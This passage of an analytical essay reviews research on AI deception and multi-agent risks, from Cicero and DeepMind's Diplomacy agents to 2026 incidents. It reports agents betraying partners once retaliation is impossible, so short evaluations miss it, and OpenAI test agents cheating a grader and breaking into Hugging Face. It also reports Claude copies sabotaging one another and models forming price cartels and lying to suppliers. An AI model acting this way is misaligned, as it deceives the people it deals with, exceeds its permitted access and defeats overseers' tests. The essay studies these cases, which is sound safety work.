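Cicero broke promises less often than people did, and was about half as good at persuading them. But players thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with only 7.1% of those from other people. They were poor at spotting lies, and recognised only five of the 45 that people told one another. They also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to people.

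In a check of about 4,800 messages, only around half of the broken promises that the program reported were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. Most messages contain no promise, so a rate of 0.8% doesn't mean that Cicero kept 99% of its promises. The program could also recognise only promises about particular moves, so it would have missed a false offer of an alliance, which is how several of the betrayals that Park and colleagues describe began.

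Still, "expert liar" looks like an exaggeration. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero was good because it had seen a lot of Diplomacy and knew what moves to make, and that it struggled to be convincing or duplicitous. An experiment with seven copies of Cicero, in which three could talk and four could not, supports him. Even the most useful form of communication added only about 0.2 territories, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

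Cicero's victories are therefore poor evidence that a machine can beat people by persuading them. The language models of 2026 may still be able to, since they are far larger and better with words.

### When does it pay to keep a promise?

While Meta tried to build one honest agent, DeepMind studied when honesty is advantageous. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) used agents that exchanged formal contracts instead of English. Ian Gemp, first author of the game-theory team's survey, was a co-author.

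The researchers took agents that had already learned to play Diplomacy without communicating and gave them two ways to reach agreements. In the simpler one, two agents could agree not to attack each other for a turn. In the other, each agent proposed exact moves for both sides, and a deal took effect if both chose the same proposal.

An agent looked for good proposals by simulating what would probably happen after each one. It then used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose one deal raises A's chance of winning by 6 percentage points and B's by 2, while another raises both by 4. The products are 12 and 16, so the agents choose the second. Agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that couldn't, as long as every contract was binding.

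The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The simplest cheats agreed to a contract and then ignored it when they moved. More sophisticated ones assumed that their partner would keep the contract and chose the move that best exploited this. The cheats won two to three times as often as the agents that always kept their contracts.

Two kinds of defence reduced this advantage. Some agents refused to deal with a cheat for the rest of the game. Others punished it by choosing moves according to this score:

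> own chance of winning − α × the cheat's chance of winning

With α set to 1, as in the experiments, an agent would accept a drop of 2 percentage points in its own chance of winning to lower the cheat's chance by 3. When most players punished cheats, cheats won less often than the players who punished them.

Finally, the researchers built an agent that learned to keep its promises until betrayal would bring a large immediate gain and its victims were too weak to retaliate. Against six punishing agents, it honoured 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1% to 2% more often than they did. In the few games where it cheated, it waited until about four-fifths of the way through on average, and it won more than half of those games.

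Kramár and colleagues present this as a success for punishment, which made nearly all communication truthful. It is also a warning to anyone who tests AI agents. An evaluator who watched this agent for most of a game would have seen almost perfect honesty, even though it was programmed to betray its partners once they could no longer retaliate. The agent kept its promises because of the balance of power, and a test can't reveal that unless it changes the balance.

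Punishment also hurts the agent that carries it out, so each agent would rather leave it to the others. The researchers found that a group of punishing agents is only close to an equilibrium, and they suggest that reputations lasting over many games, or something like a court, might help. The agents could also see at once whether a contract had been broken, because contracts listed exact moves and everyone's moves were public. Wongkamjan and colleagues' program, which dealt with promises in ordinary language, raised a false alarm about half the time, and an agent that punished on that basis would often attack an honest partner.

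### Language models join in

Cicero and DeepMind's negotiators could only play Diplomacy, but general-purpose language models can play games of deception without special training. In the text game Hoodwinked, one player secretly kills the others, and the survivors discuss who did it and vote to banish a suspect. Park and colleagues report that OpenAI's models, playing the killer, often invented an alibi or blamed someone else. More advanced models killed more players and were better at persuading the others not to banish them.

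In 2025, Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had 18 language models play a text version of Among Us, in which hidden impostors sabotage a spaceship and murder the crew. Their paper, *Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception*, reports that models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at noticing deception. This imbalance is worrying if developers want such models to monitor one another.

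The same year, Alex Duffy of the media company Every organised a series of Diplomacy games between language models. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful deceiver. It won one game after drawing Claude Opus 4 into a coalition with the promise of a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. This was a demonstration with too few games to rank the models reliably, but it suggests that models differ in how readily they betray an ally when the rules leave the choice to them.

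Google DeepMind has since made such games part of a public benchmark. In August 2025 it opened Game Arena with Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, where language models play each other, at first only at chess. In February 2026 the organisers added poker and Werewolf, in which villagers talk and vote to identify the killers hidden among them. Google DeepMind gave Werewolf an explicit safety purpose. Models have to play both villagers and killers, so the game tests how well they detect manipulation and how well they deceive, without consequences for real people.

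The two additions, poker and Werewolf, measure different things. A model that plays poker well has learned to calculate under uncertainty, and its bluffs follow from that. Werewolf requires false statements, and a model could win by spotting lies as a villager or by lying convincingly as a killer. For the stated safety purpose, the results for each role matter more than an overall ranking, because a developer would want a model's ability to detect lies to improve faster than its ability to tell them.

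### A warning, a test bed or a training ground?

A model that lies when playing a werewolf is following the game's rules, so its lies show that it can deceive, not that it tends to. *we need to talk about cicero* similarly argues that lying in Diplomacy, a game that rewards it, is banal at worst, and that the developers' euphemisms about it were the more dangerous habit. Context also matters outside games. In one test that Park and colleagues describe, GPT-4 chose 98% of the time to protect an expensive possession by sending a burglar to the wrong room, a deception most people would approve of.

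Some evidence suggests that models also deceive outside games. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, evaluators asked it to hire someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The evaluators had helped it when it got stuck but had not suggested lying. Agents have also deceived customers and rivals in business simulations. These cases suggest that a model trained to reach goals may deceive wherever deception helps, but none shows that a model's behavior in Diplomacy or Werewolf predicts its behavior at work. To establish that, researchers would have to test many models in both settings and see whether the same ones deceive.

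The Cicero episode had some influence as an early warning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cited it as evidence that AI systems can learn to deceive. Researchers outside Meta deserve much of the credit, although they relied on material Meta had released. Park and colleagues used its game records, and Wongkamjan and colleagues used its published code. But OpenAI had described the CAPTCHA episode in March 2023, five months before Park and colleagues posted their critique, so safety researchers would soon have had good reason to worry about deception even without Cicero.

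Games are more useful for testing lie detectors. A detector needs examples reliably labelled as lies, which are scarce in ordinary conversation. In Among Us, researchers know who the impostor is, and in Diplomacy they can compare a promise with the move that follows. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used Among Us to test a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They had trained it outside the game, on examples in which they told the model to pretend to be dishonest. When the classifier scored a deceptive statement and an honest one from the game, the deceptive statement scored higher more than 95% of the time. They also found internal features that helped to identify deception, but couldn't use them to make the model lie less.

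*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan et al., 2025) introduced another detector, which uses a Diplomacy agent's estimates of each position's value to spot offers that are too good to be true. It wrongly flagged fewer honest players than a language model did. This is the clearest case of game-playing technology being used against deception, because the estimates come from the kind of planner that made Cicero strong. So far the detector works on people playing Diplomacy, and nobody has shown that it would catch a fraudulent business offer.

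Researchers are also working to make agents more persuasive, which counts against these gains. Bakhtin and colleagues suggested that a successor to Cicero could use dialogue more strategically if it considered long-term relationships. Wongkamjan and colleagues list persuasion and deception among the skills a program must have to master Diplomacy. Both groups treat the weakness that made Cicero relatively harmless as a problem for future research to solve. The harm so far is probably small, since Cicero was bad at persuading people and today's models learned to persuade mostly from human writing. It would grow if developers began to reward commercial models for winning games like Werewolf, because that training would favour convincing lies.

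The effect on policy is hard to find. Park and colleagues proposed that regulators treat systems capable of deception as high-risk, that governments fund research on detecting it, and that "bot-or-not" laws require AI systems to identify themselves. The last proposal fits the evidence well. Cicero's opponents in 2022 didn't realise they were playing a program, while the players in 2024, who knew that one was taking part, could pick it out fairly well by the end of a game. But California had required some bots to identify themselves since 2019, and the European Commission had put a similar duty in its draft AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before Cicero played its first league game.

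## Was safety an aim from the start? Papers, stated purposes and careers

Google DeepMind gave safety as one of its reasons for adding Werewolf to its public benchmark in February 2026. A sceptic might suspect that the labs studied games because games were interesting and made AI more capable, and that they began to talk about safety only once other people were worried about it. The researchers' papers are a good test of this suspicion because they record the researchers' stated aims at the time.

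"Safety" here means preventing AI systems from causing harm, which is narrower than social benefit. A paper can promise better traffic flow, for example, without mentioning safety. A result published for another reason can also become useful to safety years later. This is normal in science, and it becomes relabelling only if someone claims that the result was safety work from the start.

### What the researchers said at the time

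| Date | Document | Stated purpose | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2017** | DeepMind's post on the Gathering and Wolfpack games | To understand and control systems such as the economy and traffic | No mention |
| **March 2019** | Paper on autocurricula | To explain how intelligence grows, in nature and in machines | No mention |
| **December 2020** | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | To help people and machines improve their joint welfare | A neighbouring field |
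| **September 2022** | Survey by DeepMind's game-theory team | To understand multi-agent systems and, in one area of work, to benefit humanity directly | No mention |
| **October 2025** | Job advertisement for the same team | To build "safe, beneficial, and scalable multi-agent AI" | Part of the goal |
| **June 2026** | Google DeepMind's research fund | To understand and reduce the risks from large groups of agents | The main goal |

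The "control" that Leibo and colleagues hoped for in their 2017 post was over the economy, traffic and environmental problems, not AI. They treated their trained agents as stand-ins for the self-interested people of economic theory. One of their findings, that agents with larger networks attacked their rivals more often in Gathering, now looks like a warning about AI. But in 2017 the researchers presented it as a discovery about how cooperation arises, so using it to argue that their work advanced safety is a later reinterpretation.

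The 2019 paper is the one in the series most clearly aimed at capabilities. Leibo and colleagues subtitled it "A Manifesto for Multi-Agent Intelligence Research" and advised people who study intelligence to pay more attention to how agents interact. They discussed cancer cells that stop cooperating with the rest of the body, and worker insects that start to breed for themselves. They were mainly interested in these breakdowns as challenges that push a group to come up with something new, whereas a safety researcher would probably ask how to prevent similar ones among AI agents. None of the open questions listed at the end of the paper was about harm from AI.

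Three of the autocurricula paper's four authors, Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Thore Graepel, also helped write the 2020 agenda for Cooperative AI. The agenda's first draft dates from August 2019, five months after the autocurricula paper. The same people were therefore working towards more intelligent machines and better cooperation at about the same time, so the agenda was not a later change of heart.

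Dafoe and colleagues did not call their programme safety research. They listed safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness as areas that many researchers consider important for beneficial AI, and recommended adding cooperation. They also wanted a precise definition of Cooperative AI so that it wouldn't be confused with "aligned AI" or "trustworthy AI". If they had wanted to pass off game theory as safety research, they would have welcomed that confusion. But they chose a name that conveyed a social purpose, which shows that they cared how the work looked.

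The agenda's examples range from self-driving cars that warn one another about debris on the road to pandemics and nuclear war. Some of these harms are enormous, but most come from people failing to cooperate, and AI appears mainly as part of the solution. The agenda comes closest to AI safety in its chapter on the downsides of cooperative skill, which covers collusion and coercion.

The 2022 survey describes eight areas of work, and only the last section, "MA for Good" (MA stands for multi-agent), is devoted to public benefit. Gemp and colleagues wrote there that cooperation between AI agents and their peers, human or artificial, was a key part of their motivation. They hoped for improvements in traffic flow, pandemic preparation and global trade. They also described simulations of discrimination, in which agents chose partners and could judge them either by a visible trait or by getting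 to know each one. Whether the agents learned to judge partners individually depended on how well they could process information.

This research has a social benefit, but it isn't AI safety research. Elsewhere in the survey, the team's hopes were more like those of 2019. The team had trained agents to learn routes by watching an expert, and suggested that passing on knowledge this way could lead to "more generally intelligent artificial agents".

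Stated purposes depend partly on who will read them. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) published the survey in a journal issue on multi-agent research in the United Kingdom, and its readers would have wanted to know about methods. A job advertisement has to attract applicants, some of whom want to work on safety. The difference between the 2022 survey and the 2025 advertisement may therefore exaggerate how much the team had changed.

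In its June 2026 announcement, Google DeepMind said that it had spent the past decade making individual models "more capable, helpful and safe", and called the study of sudden changes in groups of agents "a new area of research". The company was probably not trying to relabel its old work, because it had published on groups of agents throughout that decade and could have presented those papers as an early start on safety. Instead, it pointed to a framework from 2025 and a more recent paper on traps for AI agents. Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), an Israeli university's notice about the same fund, names another DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, as the first of three that inspired the fund.

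Another, more innocent reason the safety purpose came late is that the agents of 2017 collected simulated apples and could not harm anyone. Even now, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most groups of agents in use answer to a single person or company, and systems in which agents with different owners interact are only beginning to appear. DeepMind announced the fund a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it was not a response to that attack.

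The charge is therefore about half right. The game-theory researchers hoped to benefit society from at least 2017, but the earliest document in the series that names safe AI as a goal of their team dates from 2025. The safety goal was a late addition, though none of the later documents describes the earlier work as safety research.

### No multi-agent papers out of 80

Counting papers can help check what researchers say about themselves. Three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*).

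| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Enhancing human feedback** | 31 | 39% |
| **Interpretability** | 19 | 24% |
| **Robustness** | 10 | 13% |
| **Safety evaluations** | 9 | 11% |
| **Five smaller categories together** | 11 | 14% |
| **Multi-agent safety** | 0 | 0% |
| **Controlling models that may be misaligned** | 0 | 0% |

The zero for multi-agent safety looks damning for anyone who thinks the labs' game theorists were doing safety research. To interpret it, one has to know how a paper got into the count. It had to meet three conditions:

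1. The company had published it on its website, or its first author listed the company as an affiliation.
2. It came out between January 2022 and July 2024.
3. It was relevant to developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. The researchers usually judged this from the title and abstract.

To find candidate papers, the researchers read through the companies' websites and searched a large collection of preprints for titles containing safety-related words. They then put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

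Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests with unfamiliar partners, was not counted because the original paper appeared in 2021, before the period began, and the title of its 2023 successor, "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the search words. Other relevant papers were left out because their DeepMind authors were not listed first. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the count of zero understates the companies' work on multi-agent risks.

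The understatement may not be large. Delaney and colleagues cite three papers from 2023 as examples of relevant work with DeepMind contributors. If they had included all three, multi-agent safety would have had 3 papers out of 83, or 3.6%, level with research on honesty and on whether models seek power but far behind research on human feedback. Their examples may not be a full list, and a broader search could have found more.

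Searching titles for safety words is a poor measure of what the research was good for, but a fairly good measure of how researchers presented it. If DeepMind's game theorists had been eager to market their work as safety research in those years, some of their titles would probably have included such words. Delaney and colleagues note that the Game Theory & Multi-Agent team "does not describe itself in terms of safety", and cite the 2022 survey.

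### Where would a preference game go?

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, opened a discussion of the count on the LessWrong forum, where it drew criticism. Arthur Conmy, who knew the interpretability research well, thought the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's papers on that subject from the period. He listed three missing papers, and two more that would qualify under a looser definition. Oscar Delaney replied that neither search had found them, and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies inconsistently. The searches did find some short research updates from Anthropic, because they were labeled as papers on Anthropic's website. DeepMind had published similar updates as blog posts, which didn't count.

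An earlier version of the study also left out relevant papers because of a programming error, which the researchers corrected in September 2024. With so many gaps, small differences between the companies or the categories mean little.

Conmy's other complaint matters more for game theory. He said the human-feedback category was so wide that it included basically any paper on later-stage training that mentioned "aligning" something. Delaney and colleagues put debate in this category, and Delaney confirmed in the discussion that it also included OpenAI's prover–verifier games. Preference games would almost certainly be included too, since the category covers better ways of using human preferences in training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, whose first author worked at Google DeepMind, even has the category's name in its title.

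The labs' game-theory research therefore belongs partly in the largest category, human feedback (39%), and partly in an empty one (0%). Neither figure shows whether the research mattered for safety. The human feedback category also includes ordinary RLHF and training on ratings from other AI models, which involve no games. And a paper counts as safety research because of its subject, whether or not its method made a model any safer.

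Delaney and colleagues also considered why companies choose some kinds of safety research over others. They say the largest benefit of techniques like RLHF is that they make models much more helpful, so companies would have good reason to develop them even if safety didn't matter. The incentives for multi-agent safety are weaker. Suppose delivery robots from two companies block a fire exit because each is waiting for the other to move. It may not be obvious which company is to blame, so each has less to lose than if its robot had blocked the exit alone. The same uncertainty would make it hard for regulators to write a rule. Companies have a commercial reason to want agents that cooperate well, but less reason to guard against collusion.

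For these reasons Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety to progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities supported it. The 2026 fund partly fits that expectation, since DeepMind's partners include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA, a British government research agency, and the money will go to outside researchers. But DeepMind is a leading company, and the analysis of incentives gave little reason to expect one to take part. The announcement gives only a combined total, so DeepMind's share of the money is unclear.

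### How common the safety label has become

In 2019, it was normal for a paper to leave out safety. A later count covers every paper accepted from 2019 onwards by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as about AI safety or not, and treated related subjects such as fairness as separate.

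| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2019** | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| **2022** | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| **2024** | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| **2026** (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

The autocurricula paper does not discuss safety, but that is little evidence about its authors in particular, because almost no one in machine learning was writing about safety at the time. All three conferences together had only nine safety papers in 2019.

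The growth since then could mean that far more people now work on safety, or that people describe similar work differently now that safety is a respected subject. Both are probably happening. The count can't separate them because the classifier uses only titles and abstracts, and a researcher can rewrite an abstract without changing the project. For the same reason, the count can't show whether a paper improved safety beyond what ordinary progress in AI would have brought, which is the test Ren and colleagues proposed in *Safetywashing*.

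Multi-agent safety accounts for 45 of the 2,328 safety papers from all years, or 1.9%, compared with 457 on alignment training and 657 on interpretability. These counts include university papers, so the neglect that Delaney and colleagues found isn't limited to the companies. DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the 2,328 papers and led 42 of those, but the totals don't show how many came from its game theorists.

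### Where the researchers went

If researchers thought of their work as safety research, one might expect them to move on to other safety jobs. The table lists the jobs that public records establish for eight people. A blank means that the later job or its purpose is not established.

| Researcher | Years on record at DeepMind | Other posts | Purpose of latest post |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Karl Tuyls** | 2022 | Meta; imec from 2025 | Long-term AI research strategy, especially for computer hardware |
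| **Julien Perolat** | 2022 | | |
| **Thore Graepel** | 2017, 2019, 2020 | | |
| **Joel Leibo** | 2017, 2019, 2020 | | |
| **Marc Lanctot** | 2017, 2019, 2022 | | |
| **Edward Hughes** | 2019, 2020, 2022 | | |
| **Allan Dafoe** | 2024 onwards | University of Oxford in 2020 | Frontier safety and governance |
| **Shimon Whiteson** | 2026 | University of Oxford from 2015; Waymo | |

The years come from dated documents that place each person at DeepMind, so they don't show when anyone arrived or left. Leibo and Graepel did not co-write the team's 2022 survey, although it covers research that they led or helped with. Team membership is therefore a poor guide to who influenced the team's work.

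Tuyls has the best-documented career of those who led the research. He headed game-theory and multi-agent teams at DeepMind, where he helped develop DeepNash, the company's expert-level Stratego program. He also worked on TacticAI, which DeepMind developed with Liverpool Football Club to recommend tactics for corner kicks. Android Central's *Two Google DeepMind scientists could be leaving to found AI startup* cited a Bloomberg report that Tuyls and a colleague, Laurent Sifre, had given notice and were talking to investors about a new company. The company, then known as Holistic, might raise 200 million euros and build its own AI model.

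Tuyls later worked at Meta. In 2025 he joined imec, a chip research centre in Leuven, Belgium, as its chief technology officer for AI. His job is to plan long-term research, focusing on the hardware that future AI will need. He has said that he wants to study "agentic systems, reinforcement learning, and general intelligent behavior" with lasting benefits for society. Like the 2017 post and the 2022 survey, this statement combines more capable AI with a social purpose and does not mention AI safety.

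This is weak evidence that the team's leader didn't see himself mainly as a safety researcher. People also change jobs for money or family, or because they want to go home. Tuyls comes from Belgium and had spent nearly twenty years abroad, and imec presents his move to Leuven as a return to his roots.

Dafoe moved the other way, from AI governance at Oxford, where he worked in 2020, to a safety post at Google DeepMind. In 2024 he sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues take these board memberships as a sign that the companies' leaders cared more about multi-agent risks than the companies' publications suggest. Dafoe's career shows that someone with a long-standing interest in AI risk thought cooperation research was worth his time, and that DeepMind gave him a senior post. It doesn't show that the equilibrium theorists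 shared his aims.

Whiteson's team at Google DeepMind is new in 2026 and has had little time to build a record. The University of Oxford describes him as a specialist in reinforcement learning and imitation learning, with applications in robotics and video games. Waymo, the self-driving car company, bought his start-up, Latent Logic, in 2019. His background would suit either safety or capabilities work, so the team's first papers will be better evidence of its purpose.

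The table has too many blanks to show where the field's researchers went. Outside DeepMind, the clearest case is Noam Brown, who moved from Meta's game research to OpenAI, where he came to work on reasoning models. His career is as good an example for the capabilities side as Dafoe's is for the safety side.

### Good intentions and actual effects

These records are reasonable evidence of what researchers wanted and what their employers chose to publish, but weaker evidence of what the companies worked on. Delaney and colleagues say a company might keep safety research to itself because publishing it could help competitors, foreign governments or people trying to break a model's defences, and because writing a paper takes a lot of work. Much capabilities research stays secret too, including OpenAI's work with multiple agents, so it isn't clear which way the published record is biased.

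Effects can also differ from intentions. According to Delaney and colleagues, researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful and therefore more commercially attractive. Classifying the original work by its stated purpose would count it as safety research and miss this commercial effect.

Ideas discussed for another purpose can also reappear later as safety measures. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a DeepMind study from September 2026 on cheating in large groups of AI agents. As a safety measure, the researchers suggested that such groups could govern themselves through penalties that grow with repeated offences and rules that the members choose together. Leibo and colleagues had discussed similar institutions in their 2019 paper, but to explain how groups innovate. They described how groups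 penalise members who take too much from a shared resource, drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage such resources. The similarity doesn't prove that the earlier paper influenced the later one, because both sets of researchers could have taken the idea from Ostrom.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion ran into the same difficulty. Ryan Greenblatt said that counting papers was not a good strategy, and judged that researchers outside the companies had probably made more progress on safety in total. Lukas Finnveden asked whether this could be true even if the companies did far more safety research than anyone else but advanced capabilities by even more. Greenblatt replied that he had been comparing only research intended to help with safety. Finnveden's question is about net contribution, which can't be determined from a list of papers.

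## Did the research help when groups of agents misbehaved in 2026?

A real failure is better evidence, because it can show whether researchers predicted it and whether anyone had prepared for it. The largest failure of 2026 began at OpenAI as a test of hacking skills and became an attack on another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program by using one particular flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, with no access to the internet. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

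In July, one stuck agent left a request for help where other agents could read it, and they began to answer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

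The agents were trying to get passing scores. They had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the grading program to check their method too. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the grader. This was useless, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check their method.

These agents improvised three of the four things that Dafoe and colleagues thought agents need to cooperate: communication, commitment and institutions. They set up mailboxes, gave shared tasks an owner and let others veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. The system often worked badly. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied.

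A game theorist would expect agents to free-ride, using the others' discoveries and contributing nothing. Suppose an experiment eliminates an agent's own 10% chance of passing but raises the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. The group gains 0.9 passes on average, but an agent that cares only about its own score should refuse. Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding, and agents often volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs. The sacrifice was sometimes small, as when one agent reasoned that giving up its own prospects was "rational" because they were already close to zero.

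Agents also helped each other overcome doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. A few refused on ethical grounds, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a person.

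Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% figure can't be applied to ordinary agents. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the grader, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help their peers, with many agents in more than one group. The investigators did not check these labels closely. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

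### The safeguards that weren't running

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It also ran the tests without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its commercial products. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests.

OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a new test, adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT made models less likely to break into other systems, in some cases at least 100 times less likely. OpenAI produced these figures itself, after it knew what had gone wrong, but they suggest that ordinary safeguards could have prevented the attack without game theory.

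One team at OpenAI had also noticed part of the problem in late May, when it saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. But the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Their repairs erased the agents' message board, and the agents built another within days.

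### Turf wars and group mistakes

OpenAI's agents cooperated when they should have worked alone. The following month, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described experiments that found the opposite failure. Three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed.

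The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, sometimes with malicious code disguised as another agent's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one copy locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some a copy first won by force and then backed down.

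Similarity between agents didn't prevent these fights, and it caused trouble elsewhere. When Claude agents could talk to each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. This counts against the hope that near-copies will cooperate because they expect to make the same choice, since these agents all chose to defect. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity sent so many requests that in one run the system accepted only 117 out of 2.4 million.

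Groups of agents were also poor at using what their members knew. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that the shared facts favoured the wrong option. The group could choose correctly only if an agent with a decisive private fact spoke up and the others believed it. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

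### Cartels and vending machines

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product, which they all bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. Economists call this kind of price competition a Bertrand game. In a single round, sellers have a reason to undercut one another until hardly any profit is left, but repeated rounds can make a cartel worthwhile.

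Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each item, and 30 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge 14, each serves ten customers and earns 40 a round. A seller that drops its price to 13 serves all 30 customers and earns 90. But if the others then start a price war that brings the price down to 10, that seller earns nothing in later rounds. After three rounds it has still earned only 90, compared with the 120 it would have earned by staying in the cartel.

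The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When Anthropic removed every direct way to communicate, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Banning private messages would therefore not have stopped the collusion.

Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, puts this temptation in a longer business simulation. Each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as it can. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there.

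Anthropic blamed Claude's misconduct in the Arena on training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and left both kinds of training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson says the bad behaviour disappeared, which is slightly too generous. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception or attempts to gain power, but the model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors. It also did much worse than the previous Opus and Sonnet models on the single-player version of the test. A company that sells business agents might be reluctant to accept that drop in performance.

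Misconduct wasn't necessary for success, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting true prices to suppliers and paying customers their refunds, although it too joined cartels.

Claude's improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that this later model lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. In a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 then set a Vending-Bench record while inventing bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). To test Anthropic's explanation, outsiders would need to know whether Fable 5 and Opus 5 received the training that Opus 4.8 lacked.

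### What earlier research had foreseen

Anderson writes that none of the main incidents was "unanticipated". He cites as evidence the 2025 classification of multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, which his employer, the Cooperative AI Foundation, has reason to promote. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which he also cites, warned of rogue swarms and of attackers who divide a harmful task among several agents.

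In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers had also written about large groups of agents. *Virtual Agent Economies*, co-written by Joel Leibo, who worked on the Gathering experiments, warned that an economy of AI agents could form without anyone planning it and become closely tied to the human economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* argued that general intelligence might first appear in a network of less capable agents. It proposed markets with controlled boundaries, where people could audit the agents' dealings and agents would have reputations to protect.

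The table compares these and other warnings with events. The first row concerns a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

| What happened | Earlier warning | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| **Hackers gave Claude agents parts of a spying campaign that looked harmless separately** | Attackers will divide harmful tasks among agents | Closely |
| **Claude agents fixed prices, even without talking** | Pricing programs can collude | Closely |
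| **Newer Claude models wasted less of their joint work on software** | Miscoordination will become rarer as models improve | Closely, in one set of experiments |
| **Mythos 5 ended turf wars with a truce more often than older models** | Conflict could get worse as models improve | The result points the other way |
| **OpenAI's agents did together what one probably could not have done alone** | Groups can have abilities or goals that no member has | Only in general terms |
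| **Agents obeyed strangers and risked their own scores for them** | Rogue swarms can arise from bad objectives | Only loosely |

The third row needs a qualification. In a project with 80 agents, copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared program, but few became part of it. Newer models completed most of their changes, but copies of Opus 4.8 and of an early version of Mythos did so largely by avoiding the files of other copies. Only Sonnet 5 both shared its work and completed it.

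Hammond and colleagues said only that conflict could get worse, so the turf wars don't refute their claim. Anthropic concluded that a model's willingness to get along with others was separate from its other abilities, and noted that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. DeepMind's 2017 experiments had suggested the same separation, since agents with larger networks fought more in one game and cooperated more in the other.

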